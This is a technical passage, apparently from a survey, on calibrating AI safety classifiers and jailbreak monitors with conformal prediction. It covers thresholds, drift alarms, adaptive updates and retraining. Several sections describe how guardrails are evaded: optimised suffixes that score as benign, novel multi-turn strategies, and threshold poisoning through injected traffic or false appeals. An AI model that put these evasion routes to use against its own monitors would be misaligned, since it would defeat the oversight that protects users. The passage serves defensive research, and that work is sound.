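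The correction matters less for larger calibration sets. With 200 benign prompts and a 5% limit, it moves the threshold from the eleventh-highest score to the tenth-highest, and the average false-positive rate falls from 5.5% to just under 5%.

If the calibration set is too small, k is greater than n and the rule flags nothing. A 5% limit needs at least 19 benign inputs, a 1% limit needs 99, and a 0.05% limit needs 1,999.

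Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, write the same rule with a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

The classifier flags x if p(x) is at most α. In the example, a prompt that scores 0.60 has a p-value of 2/11, or about 0.18, so the classifier flags it when α is 0.20. The p-value ranks the prompt against benign inputs and is not the probability that the prompt is benign.

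### Which error the guarantee covers

Calibrating on benign inputs limits false positives but does not guarantee any level of recall. To limit misses, the operator calibrates on attacks instead. For a maximum miss rate β, the threshold is the ⌊(n + 1)β⌋-th lowest of the n attack scores, and the classifier flags every input that scores at or above it.

The five attacks in the first part scored 0.35, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. With β at 20%, the threshold is the lowest of these, 0.35, and the chance of missing a new attack is 1/6, or 17%. That threshold also flags three of the ten benign prompts. The rule for false positives requires a threshold of at least 0.55 and the rule for misses requires at most 0.35, so no threshold satisfies both. The operator has to accept more errors of one kind or find a classifier that better separates attacks from benign prompts.

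Bista and colleagues measured how much recall classifiers lose when false positives are limited. They tested three classifiers on phishing and spam emails: BERT, a text encoder they fine-tuned for the task, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, general-purpose models they prompted for a probability. They aimed for a 1% false-positive rate and compared ordinary thresholds from a validation set with conformal thresholds from 2,000 legitimate emails.

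| Classifier | False positives, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

GPT-4o lost the most recall because it gave only ten distinct scores. One possible threshold flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails and the next one up flagged 0.1%, so the conformal rule required the stricter one. Bista and colleagues reduced this problem by letting GPT-4o's answers vary and averaging three for each email, which gave finer scores. Recall was 73.2% with averaging and 28.5% with a single such answer, at a false-positive rate of about 0.5% in both cases.

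The conformal correction accounts for almost none of the difference in the table, since with 2,000 emails it moves the threshold by only one position. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain Claude's 4.0%. A threshold with that false-positive rate would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation set, where a 1% limit allows 17. A more likely reason is how the ordinary method handled emails tied at the threshold. An ordinary quantile that handled ties correctly would probably have done about as well as the conformal one.

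### Exchangeability and new attacks

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines data as exchangeable if changing their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This means that if someone shuffled a new input in with the calibration inputs, nobody could pick it out more reliably than by chance. Random samples from a source that does not change are exchangeable.

Live traffic is often not exchangeable with the calibration data. The thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on Dolly's curated instructions produced far more errors than allowed on real users' prompts. A conformal correction would not have prevented this, because the two kinds of prompt are not exchangeable.

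A miss-rate guarantee calibrated on old attacks does not extend to new ones. Attackers look for prompts that get low scores, so a successful new technique will tend to score below most of the calibration attacks, and the miss rate can rise well above β. A limit on false positives still holds under new attacks, but recall can collapse, as the fourth part showed.

Bista and colleagues show that if the distribution of benign inputs changes by a total variation distance of ε, the false-positive rate is at most α + ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. In the earlier example where a new customer group made up 10% of benign traffic, ε is at most 10%, so a false-positive rate limited to 5% could rise to at most 15%. The actual rate was 10.9%.

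The same reasoning applies to a limit on misses. If half of all attacks switch to a new technique, the bound allows the miss rate to rise by 50 percentage points, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Weighted and online conformal methods, covered in the next part, are designed to correct for such changes.

### What the average hides

The guarantee holds on average over future inputs and possible calibration sets, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. It therefore does not apply to each kind of attack separately. Suppose 95% of attacks are role-play prompts and 5% are translations into a rare language. A classifier that catches all the role-play prompts and misses every translation would still meet a 5% limit on misses.

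*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can provide a guarantee for every kind of input without assumptions about the data. An operator can still calibrate separately on each known attack family and use the lowest threshold. With a 5% limit on misses, this requires at least 19 examples of each family, and it provides no guarantee for families that nobody has seen yet.

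The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but each operator has only one, so an operator's true false-positive rate can still exceed the limit. With 200 benign prompts and a 5% limit, the true rate will be between 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets, which is only slightly lower than the range without the correction.

A stronger guarantee limits the risk from an unlucky calibration set. The operator chooses a small δ, such as 5%, and requires the error rate to stay below the limit with probability 1 − δ over random draws of the calibration data. With 200 benign prompts, the threshold would have to rise from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest. The average false-positive rate would then be about 2.5%, half the operator's limit, and recall would also fall.

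*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this stronger guarantee to guardrails that return only a verdict. Such a guardrail has no threshold to adjust, but its operator can change the system prompt that tells the model what to block. The paper's simpler method generates a pool of system prompts, counts how many held-out attacks each one misses, and calculates an upper confidence limit on each prompt's miss rate. It then picks the prompt that allows the most benign inputs among those whose limit is below the target.

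Testing more candidates requires more attacks, because each test adds a chance of error. To certify a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, a single candidate has to catch all of 59 attacks. If ten candidates are tested, certifying one that misses nothing takes 104 attacks. A second method rewrites the system prompts during the search and limits how much information the search gets from the held-out attacks, so that the guarantee stays valid. On four datasets of injections, system-prompt leaks and disclosures of sensitive information, Jawad and colleagues found that miss rates on new test data stayed within the target. These guarantees also assume that future attacks come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

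### Stopping a conversation in time

Some jailbreaks unfold over several messages, each of which may look harmless. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal prediction to whole conversations of this kind. It scores the conversation after every turn and ends it once the score crosses a threshold. The threshold stays the same throughout the conversation, so it is fixed in the sense used here.

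For calibration, the developer needs malicious conversations labeled with the first turn at which the model gave an unsafe answer. Conf-Guard stops a conversation in time if the score crosses the threshold at or before that turn. The conformal rule therefore uses each conversation's most suspicious score up to that turn, just as it would use the score of a single prompt. Under this rule, a developer who wants to stop a share γ of attacks chooses the most lenient threshold that stops at least ⌈(n + 1)γ⌉ of the n calibration conversations in time.

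The guarantee is that, on average, at most a fraction 1 − γ of malicious conversations show the user an unsafe answer. It requires the conversations to be exchangeable, but not the turns within each one, so an attacker may adapt from one message to the next. The conversations would be exchangeable if the developer hired red teams (people paid to attack the model) at random from the same pool as future attackers, but real attackers do not come from the pool that developers hire from.

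The guarantee does not limit how many benign conversations the system ends, which depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues built scores from six classifiers: Qwen3Guard-8B, Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, the HarmBench classifier and Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety. They combined each with an outlier score, the average distance from a turn's embedding to those of the five most similar turns in a set of benign conversations. One combination adds the two scores. Others end the conversation when either score crosses its threshold, or only when both have.

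Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three datasets. For two of them, one built with Gemini models and the other with GPT models, they had one language model attack another with 13 strategies on ten topics. The third combined attacks by human red-teamers with benign conversations from WildChat. Each dataset had a version with an ordinary target model and one with a target instructed to comply. Across 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, they found no violation of the guarantee beyond sampling noise.

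The next table compares Conf-Guard with the best single classifier when the system checks both prompts and responses. Both use thresholds at which the system ends 5% of benign conversations. The last column gives the conformal guarantee's upper limit on successful attacks at that threshold.

| Conversations | Attacks that succeed, best single classifier | Attacks that succeed, Conf-Guard | Guaranteed limit |
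|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks, compliant target | 56.2% | 47.2% | 55.5% |
| Human attacks, ordinary target | 31.4% | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| Gemini, compliant target | 13.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini, ordinary target | 9.6% | 10.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT, compliant target | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT, ordinary target | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

The improvements come from the outlier score, not the conformal threshold, since every system in the table has the same rate of false refusals. They are small on the generated attacks. On the human attacks they are larger but uncertain, because each test set had fewer than 90 malicious conversations. The 3.4% in the fifth row exceeds its 3.0% limit by about one conversation in 208.

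The last column also shows that a guarantee may be weak at a tolerable rate of false refusals. Against human attacks on the compliant target, an operator who accepts 5% false refusals can guarantee only that no more than 55.5% of attacks will succeed. The operator can always choose a stricter guarantee, but would then end more benign conversations.

GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a guard, gives only a verdict, so it is the closest here to a classifier with an untuned threshold. On the four generated datasets, it ended no benign conversations but let 53% to 73% of attacks succeed. Conf-Guard also ended no benign conversations, and it let 8% to 34% of attacks succeed. GPT-4.1 did better than Conf-Guard in one of the twelve comparisons, which used human attacks and showed the systems only the prompts.

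The outlier score and the labels probably make these results look better than they would on live traffic. The benign reference conversations came from the same source as the benign test conversations, which makes the test conversations look especially normal. Tehabsim and colleagues saw a similar advantage for MTK on Dolly. Some labels are also debatable. In a published example, Conf-Guard ends a conversation when the user asks how sports fans have unsettled rival teams in the past. The question is labeled as a jailbreak attempt, but an ordinary fan might ask it too.

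### How many calibration conversations are enough

Malicious conversations are expensive to collect, so Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on random subsets of 15, 30, 45 and 60. The guarantee still held in their tests, and the results with 60 were close to those with all 416.

The guarantee holds at any size because the rule becomes stricter when data are scarce. With 15 conversations, it cannot promise to stop more than 15/16 of attacks, or 94%, without ending every conversation at the start. A small set also makes the true rate less predictable. If the target is to stop 90% of attacks, and every attack would otherwise succeed, the rates work out as follows:

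| Calibration conversations | Calibration attacks that may get through | Average share of new attacks that succeed | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 6.3% | 0.2% to 22% |
| 60 | 5 | 9.8% | 4% to 18% |
| 416 | 40 | 9.8% | 7% to 13% |

A developer with 15 conversations would therefore usually end more benign conversations than necessary, and could still, by bad luck, let through twice as many attacks as intended.

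### Unseen attack strategies

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately broke exchangeability. They calibrated on 10 of the 13 strategies and tested on the other three (Crescendo, ActorAttack and Foot in the Door), which all approach the harmful request gradually. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in others, such as when Prompt Guard 2 was the underlying classifier.

This was a mild test because the same language model wrote all the attacks, and the ten calibration strategies included other gradual ones, such as Chain of Attack. Nobody designed the three held-out strategies to evade Conf-Guard, either. A larger change in the attacks could do far more damage, and Conf-Guard would not warn the operator because it does not check whether new attacks still resemble the calibration set.

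### Detecting attacks from outside the calibration set

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a check. It treats each combination of a known attack method and a target model as a separate source with its own calibration set. Its detectors monitor a stream of attack prompts and raise an alarm if the stream matches no known source.

For each source, the method reduces the protected model's activations to at most 32 dimensions and measures how far a prompt lies from the source's average, relative to the source's spread. It then converts this distance into a conformal p-value. A low p-value means the prompt would be unusual for that source.

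The main detector, Persist-3, averages −log p over the last ten prompts, separately for each source, and keeps the smallest average. It raises an alarm when the smallest average exceeds a threshold three times in a row. Using the smallest average is necessary because prompts from source A look strange compared with source B, so a rule that reacted to any single mismatch would constantly raise false alarms.

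Prompts from a known source average about 1 on this scale when compared with that source's calibration set. The main experiment used a threshold of 2.556, so an alarm occurs only if the geometric mean p-value is below about 0.08 for every known source.

Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, and with SR-RAW, a version that omits a conservative adjustment to the p-values. They used eleven attack methods, four models and two benchmarks, and left out one method at a time, for a total of 330 configurations. Each stream had 1,000 attack prompts and either came from one known source throughout or switched source halfway. The researchers chose thresholds using only known sources, allowing alarms on at most 1% of streams from one source and 5% of streams that switched between two known sources.

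| Detector | Unseen sources detected | Alarms with one known source | Alarms after a switch between known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW | 64.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% |
| SR-RAW | 72.0% | 8 of 1,835 | 0% |

Persist-3 missed more than half of the unseen sources even after 500 prompts from each. It tended to miss methods that resembled known ones. Across the eleven methods, detection had a correlation of 0.98 with the unseen method's distance from the nearest known method. Missing an attack that resembles a known one is harmless if the existing classifier catches both, but the known one may be an attack the classifier already misses.

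The conformal guarantee covers each p-value on its own. Qian and colleagues choose the alarm threshold by experiment and note that their theory doesn't guarantee any particular alarm rate for it. The alarm rate can also depend on the length of the stream. In a follow-up with thresholds chosen for a stricter alarm limit, SR-DKW raised alarms on none of the 40-prompt streams from a known source, but on 14.8% of the 1,000-prompt streams. Persist-3 raised alarms on 1.0% of the 1,000-prompt streams.

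Frequent switching between sources causes both false alarms and missed detections. When a stream changed between known sources every five prompts, Persist-3 raised a false alarm on 61% of streams, compared with 2.7% when the source changed every 40 prompts. When unseen and known sources alternated every three prompts, it detected only 8% of the unseen segments, though it raised an alarm during at least one unseen segment in 61% of streams.

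Qian and colleagues also added the detectors to two existing classifiers protecting Llama-2, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to a stricter review. MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, and this rose to 47.1% with Persist-3 and 49.7% with SR-DKW. Prompt Guard 2 alone blocked 30.4%, which rose to 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with SR-DKW.

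These gains depend on the assumption that the review stops every harmful response. Extra reviews can never reduce the number of blocked attacks, so some improvement was almost certain. Every 100 extra reviews stopped five to eight more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Persist-3 also used a threshold from an earlier experiment. At that threshold, it raised alarms on 10.3% of validation streams that switched between known sources, about twice the intended limit.

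The biggest gap is that these streams contained only attacks. Ordinary prompts do not come from a known attack source either, so a stream of them could well trigger the alarm. An operator would first have to separate out the attacks, for example by running the detector only on prompts that a classifier flags. But this would leave out the new attacks that the classifier misses, which are the ones the operator most needs to find.

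## Detecting a shift and re-setting the threshold during operation

An operator can keep a threshold up to date by running a monitor that compares recent scores with a reference sample and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. After an alarm, the operator or an automatic rule chooses a new threshold. Some methods skip the alarm and adjust the threshold after every input.

Choosing the new threshold is the hardest step, because it depends on which recent inputs were benign, and live traffic arrives without labels.

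### Raising an alarm

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor on four classifiers: the text encoders DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance,

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of recent scores are at or below 0.2, D is at least 0.3. The reference was the first 100 or 200 scores in a stream, and the window of recent scores had the same length. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 benign streams, recorded the largest distance in each, and took the 97th percentile.

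Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five shifted sets. Combining the five sets with four classifiers, two window lengths and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs. A detection counted as validated if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift caused no alarm.

The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in every run, so all the failures were alarms that came too early or on the unshifted stream. The average delay was 39.7 inputs with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. Leong posted the study in June 2026 and later reran all 800 cases after fixing errors in the detector's code, but these results barely changed.

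The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift:

| Classifier | Reworded prompts | Singlish prompts | Long benign wrapper | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

These delays are probably much shorter than an operator would see, because the traffic changed from entirely benign to mostly harmful at a single point. If attacks replace a share m of benign traffic, the underlying KS distance is at most m. A rise in attacks from one input in a thousand to one in a hundred therefore changes it by less than 0.01, whereas the alarm level for DeBERTa in one of Leong's tests was 0.29.

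In a simulation with a constant share of attacks, the monitor detected at least 80% of shifts only when attacks made up at least 20% of inputs, and detection took about 365 inputs. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share after about 930 inputs.

### False alarms about shifts

On benign streams of 500 prompts, the rate at which the monitor falsely detected a shift ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These false alarms take up staff time. A service with a million prompts a day would have 2,000 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day.

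More varied benign traffic made the problem worse. Leong combined benign prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, and monitored DeBERTa's scores. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

Real traffic could be harder still, because Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. On mixed traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate approached 100% in one run but barely changed in another.

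Traffic also changes from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines alarms for attempts to copy a model by querying it from many accounts. With thresholds set on early weeks for a 1% false alarm rate, the alarms went off in 12% of later weeks that contained no attack. Simulating normal weeks by randomly resampling accounts did not help, because this removes the clusters and trends found in real traffic. The paper recommends resampling whole past weeks instead and comparing each with an earlier reference period. Even then, only one of the tests it compared kept false alarms within the target.

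### Attacks that score as benign

An alarm based on scores cannot detect attacks that score like benign inputs. If attacks have the same score distribution as benign inputs, the overall distribution stays the same no matter how many of the inputs are attacks.

Leong demonstrated this with 22 harmful prompts whose suffixes had been optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe. A monitor on DeBERTa's scores detected the shift in only 2 of 40 runs. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's average score from 0.05 to 0.78, and a monitor on those scores detected the shift in 14 of 40 runs. Every run used the same 22 prompts, so these figures are not reliable estimates of detection rates.

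A monitor can compare embeddings instead of scores. In a separate test on three of the five shifts, Leong's version detected all 120 shifted streams as soon as its window was full. But embeddings also change when harmless users raise new topics, so an alarm does not show whether the traffic has become more dangerous.

### Rolling quantiles

The simplest way to update a threshold is a rolling quantile. The operator keeps the most recent n benign scores and sets the threshold at their 1 − α quantile, where α is the allowed false-positive rate.

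A short window adapts quickly but gives a noisy threshold. *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that window size determines sensitivity and is often hard to tune. For a 1% budget, limiting the relative error to about 10% takes 10,000 benign prompts, as calculated earlier. After a sudden change, replacing all the old data in a window of that size takes about 15 minutes at a million prompts a day, or ten days at a thousand.

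A bigger problem is that the operator usually does not know which inputs are benign. In the earlier example with normal distributions, where benign scores average 0 and attacks 2.5, an operator who uses the 95th percentile of all traffic gets a result that depends on the share of attacks in the window:

| Share of attacks | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 5% | 80% |
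| 1% | 1.72 | 4.3% | 78% |
| 5% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 66% |
| 20% | 3.18 | 0.07% | 25% |

Like quantile transfer after a model update, the rule flags a constant share of traffic, so a wave of attacks raises the threshold.

Removing flagged inputs from the window causes the opposite problem. Suppose all traffic is benign and the operator repeatedly replaces the window with recent inputs that the classifier allowed. The highest-scoring 5% are missing from the first new window, so its 95th percentile is too low and the classifier flags 9.75% of traffic. The next update raises this to 14.3%, and after ten updates the classifier flags 43% of benign inputs.

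### Correcting for attacks in the window

An operator who knows the recall r and the false-positive rate f can estimate the share of attacks π from the share of traffic flagged, q:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a flag rate of 8% means that 4% of inputs are attacks. Shire and Kim refer to established methods for this kind of correction, which assume that only the share of attacks has changed. But harmless new users can also raise the flag rate, as the first part explained.

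*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which concerns detectors of unfamiliar inputs, proposes a cautious correction. It sets the threshold at the quantile

1 − α(1 − π_up) + ε

of all scores in the window, where π_up is an upper estimate of the share of attacks and ε allows for sampling error. If attacks are no more common than π_up, the false-positive rate stays within α even if every flagged input is benign.

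This protects ordinary users but can lower recall. With 20% attacks and a 5% budget, the rule flags at most 4% of traffic, so recall cannot exceed 20%. Because the rule also allows for sampling error, a strict budget requires a large window. With a 1% budget and a 5% chance of failure, the rule flags nothing until the window contains about 18,600 inputs.

The paper also proves that an operator cannot use unlabelled data alone to distinguish a change in benign inputs from contamination by attacks. The operator also needs outside information, such as labels for a random sample of recent traffic. That sample has to include inputs the classifier flagged, or the threshold will drift downwards as in the example above.

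### Adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method for data that changes over time. Adaptive conformal inference corrects the threshold after each observed error, which keeps the long-run error rate close to a target without assuming that future inputs resemble past ones.

To limit false positives, an operator can set the threshold at the 1 − α(t) quantile of a benign calibration set. The working level α(t) starts at the target α and changes after each benign input:

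α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the classifier flagged the benign input and 0 if it allowed the input, and γ controls the size of each step.

Suppose α is 0.05 and γ is 0.01. If the classifier flags the first benign input, the new level is 0.05 + 0.01 × (0.05 − 1) = 0.0405, and the threshold rises from the 95th percentile to about the 96th. If it allows the next benign input, the level becomes 0.0405 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.041, and the threshold drops slightly. Reversing the effect of one false alarm on the level takes 19 correct decisions, so the method tends towards one false alarm per 20 benign inputs.

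Gibbs and Candès prove that after T decisions, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

In this example, the bound is 96/T. It is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 benign inputs and just under one point after 10,000.

This bound applies only to the average over the whole period, so the method can perform poorly for short stretches. Six false alarms in a row would take the level from 0.05 to −0.007. A level below zero means an infinite threshold, so the classifier would allow the next 14 benign inputs and any attacks that arrived among them. A smaller γ makes such swings less likely but slows adaptation. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments.

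The method was tested on stock-market volatility, where later prices reveal the right answer. A safety classifier usually gets no such feedback, because someone has to review a flagged prompt to determine whether it was benign or an attack.

If the target is a false-positive rate, an operator could review only the flagged inputs and treat the allowed ones as benign, which is nearly right when attacks are rare. But to meet a target on missed attacks, the operator would need to find the attacks that the classifier allowed, and many of these may never be discovered.

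### Late, missing and wrong labels

El Halabi and Brandt worked out the effect of late labels in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). If each label arrives d decisions late, the update rule splits into d separate sequences, each updated once every d decisions. The bound in the example grows from 96/T to 96d/T. With labels 1,000 decisions late, the bound guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target only after 9.6 million decisions.

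Delays can also make the threshold overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that a system may make several more decisions before it can measure the effect of an update. During a burst of false alarms, for example, the system could keep raising the threshold after it is already high enough.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, studied a system that gets no feedback on its decisions. For each input, it either makes a decision or requests the true label. It requests labels at random and uses them to estimate how well every candidate threshold would have done. This method suits a monitor that sends some prompts to a person or a stronger model.

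The researchers tested the method with a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe category and 13 categories of risk. The classifier's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on versions rewritten to evade it. The method returns a set of possible categories, and a smaller set is more useful. It used labels for about 5% of prompts, while adaptive conformal inference used all the labels. The method's sets had to be somewhat larger to include the right category equally often.

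These sets were still too large to settle many decisions about whether to block or allow a prompt. In one setting on the rewritten prompts, they contained three categories on average. The set included the right category for 72% of prompts, although the formula guarantees only 48% for a stream of that length. Longer streams need labels for a smaller share of prompts. For a million prompts, the formula calls for 10,000 labels, or 1%. The guarantee also assumes that attackers choose all their prompts in advance, without reacting to the system's decisions.

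Wrong labels can push the threshold steadily in one direction. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, show that the long-run guarantee fails if errors in one direction outnumber those in the other. Suppose attackers appeal against correct blocks, and the number of appeals that reviewers mistakenly accept equals 3% of benign traffic. With a 5% target, adaptive conformal inference would raise the threshold until the true false-positive rate was about 2%. In the example with normal distributions, recall would fall from 80% to 68%.

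One remedy is to reject reports of false alarms that cannot be true. If the threshold is above every possible score, the classifier cannot have flagged anything, so any reported false alarm must be wrong. This prevents extreme drift but does not catch false reports when the threshold is in its normal range.

### Weighted conformal adaptation

An operator without new labels can instead reweight the old calibration examples to resemble current traffic. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this approach for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. Each calibration example gets the weight

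w(x) = (probability of x in current traffic) / (probability of x in the calibration data)

and the threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores.

Suppose a benign calibration set is 90% casual and 10% medical, while current benign traffic is evenly split. Casual scores have a mean of 0 and medical scores a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The unweighted 95th percentile of the calibration scores gives a threshold of 1.84, which flags 11.7% of current benign traffic. Giving each casual example a weight of 0.56 and each medical one a weight of 5 raises the threshold to 2.34, which lowers the flagged share to 5%.

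The weights are known here. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the method compensates for the shift if the ratio of probabilities is known, but an operator normally has to estimate it. Leong estimated it by training a logistic regression to distinguish the embeddings of calibration prompts from those of prompts after the shift, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

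Leong's system gives each prompt a set of possible labels and abstains unless the set contains exactly one of "safe" and "unsafe". Coverage is the share of prompts whose set includes the true label, with a target of 90%. The table shows how many percentage points weighting added to coverage after a shift:

| Classifier | Public jailbreaks | Reworded prompts | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
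| DeBERTa | +16.0 | +39.0 | +2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +10.0 |
| ShieldGemma | +7.5 | +0.5 | +6.0 |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, the logistic regression separated the calibration prompts perfectly from current traffic, so every calibration prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because these weights were equal, they left the calibration distribution unchanged. The small remaining gains came at least partly from a fixed weight of 1 that Leong's code assigns to each new prompt, which raised the quantile from about 90% to 93%.

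High-dimensional embeddings make this collapse likely. Each embedding has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, while the calibration set had only 300 prompts, so a linear model can separate small groups by chance. When Leong randomly split benign prompts into two groups for Text-Moderation, the regression was 94% accurate on its training data but close to chance on held-out prompts. Other factors also matter, since DeBERTa's weights did not collapse in this test even though its embeddings are as large as Text-Moderation's.

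Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to the 32 directions with the most variation. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both classifiers' weights did. Leong did not measure the improvement in coverage on the other shifts.

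These gains do not show that the classifiers became better at separating attacks from benign prompts. The calibration prompts were all benign and the shifted prompts were all labelled harmful. Because the labels changed along with the inputs, weighting the benign prompts cannot make them representative of attacks.

Higher coverage may also mean that the system makes fewer decisions. If q is the weighted quantile of the benign scores, the set includes "unsafe" for any prompt that scores at least 1 − q, and "safe" for any that scores at most q. Raising q therefore increases coverage of harmful prompts. At q = 1, coverage is 100%, but every set contains both labels, so the system always abstains. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so the number of prompts that would need review is unknown.

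### Protecting the threshold from manipulation

Anyone who can send traffic to a system can influence a threshold that the system learns from that traffic. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly detection, warns that gradually adding unusual data can raise a dynamic threshold until the detector misses real attacks.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed how an attacker can inject data to manipulate a detector that compares new network traffic with the average of past traffic. If the detector keeps all past examples, the amount of data the attacker must inject grows exponentially with how far they want to move the average. If it keeps only a fixed number of recent examples, the amount grows linearly, so the limited memory that lets a detector adapt also makes it easier to manipulate.

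They also show that an operator can make the attack arbitrarily difficult by limiting the share of traffic an attacker controls and the number of false positives the attack can cause. An operator could do this by capping how much each account contributes to the calibration data and stopping updates if false positives on separate trusted data exceed a limit.

Strict budgets need especially tight limits on each user's influence. If an attacker controls a share ν of the window and fills it with high-scoring inputs, a rolling quantile with budget α can push the false-positive rate down to

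(α − ν) / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 1% of the window can lower the rate only to about 4% if the budget is 5%, but if the budget is 1%, they can raise the threshold above every benign score, and recall may collapse.

A trusted calibration set avoids most of this risk. The operator has people label a random sample of traffic and sets the threshold using only the examples they confirm as benign. The operator also needs to add new examples regularly, so that the set doesn't become outdated, and to keep out attacks mislabelled as benign.

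Limiting how fast the threshold can move gives staff time to notice a problem, but it also slows legitimate corrections. If benign scores rise by 0.5 and the threshold can move by at most 0.1 a day, the correction takes five days. An operator can also cap the threshold at a fixed value that keeps recall on a labelled set of known attacks above a minimum.

Human approval matters most when an update would make the classifier more lenient. Before approving such an update, a reviewer can check recent alarms and test the proposed threshold on fresh benign examples and on each known type of attack. Leong recommends investigating alarms caused by benign drift rather than letting them trigger enforcement automatically.

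If no threshold passes these checks, the scores need to change. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose adding a small layer that estimates when the classifier's decision is wrong. After a shift, their maintenance loop updates this layer first, and fine-tunes the classifier only if the update does not fix the problem within a fixed number of labels.

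## Retraining the classifier instead of moving the threshold

Moving the threshold does not change any scores, so it cannot fix a classifier that scores attacks below benign prompts. Retraining changes the scores and can make the attacks score higher than the benign prompts.

For a linear probe with the score w·h(x) + b, moving the threshold has the same effect as changing b. Retraining the probe also changes w, which determines how the inputs rank by score. Fine-tuning a whole guard model changes h(x) as well, so the new model can separate inputs that had nearly identical activations in the old one.

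In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B to recognise harmful requests, then applied it to 100 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. Llama gave a harmful answer to 27 of them. The classifier mostly scored these successful attacks below the failed ones, separating the two with an AUROC of 0.220. At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of benign prompts, it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. A lower threshold raised these rates to 80.8% and 29.6%, but flagged 11.1% of benign prompts.

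Luo and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the same attention data, with labels for whether each attack had worked. Its AUROC was 0.930, or 0.875 on kinds of templates left out of training. When each classifier blocked 35 of the 100 prompts, the old one missed 23 successful attacks and the new one missed about four. The sample is small and the two classifiers had different tasks, but the result shows that the model's internal signals contained useful information that no threshold on the old score could recover.

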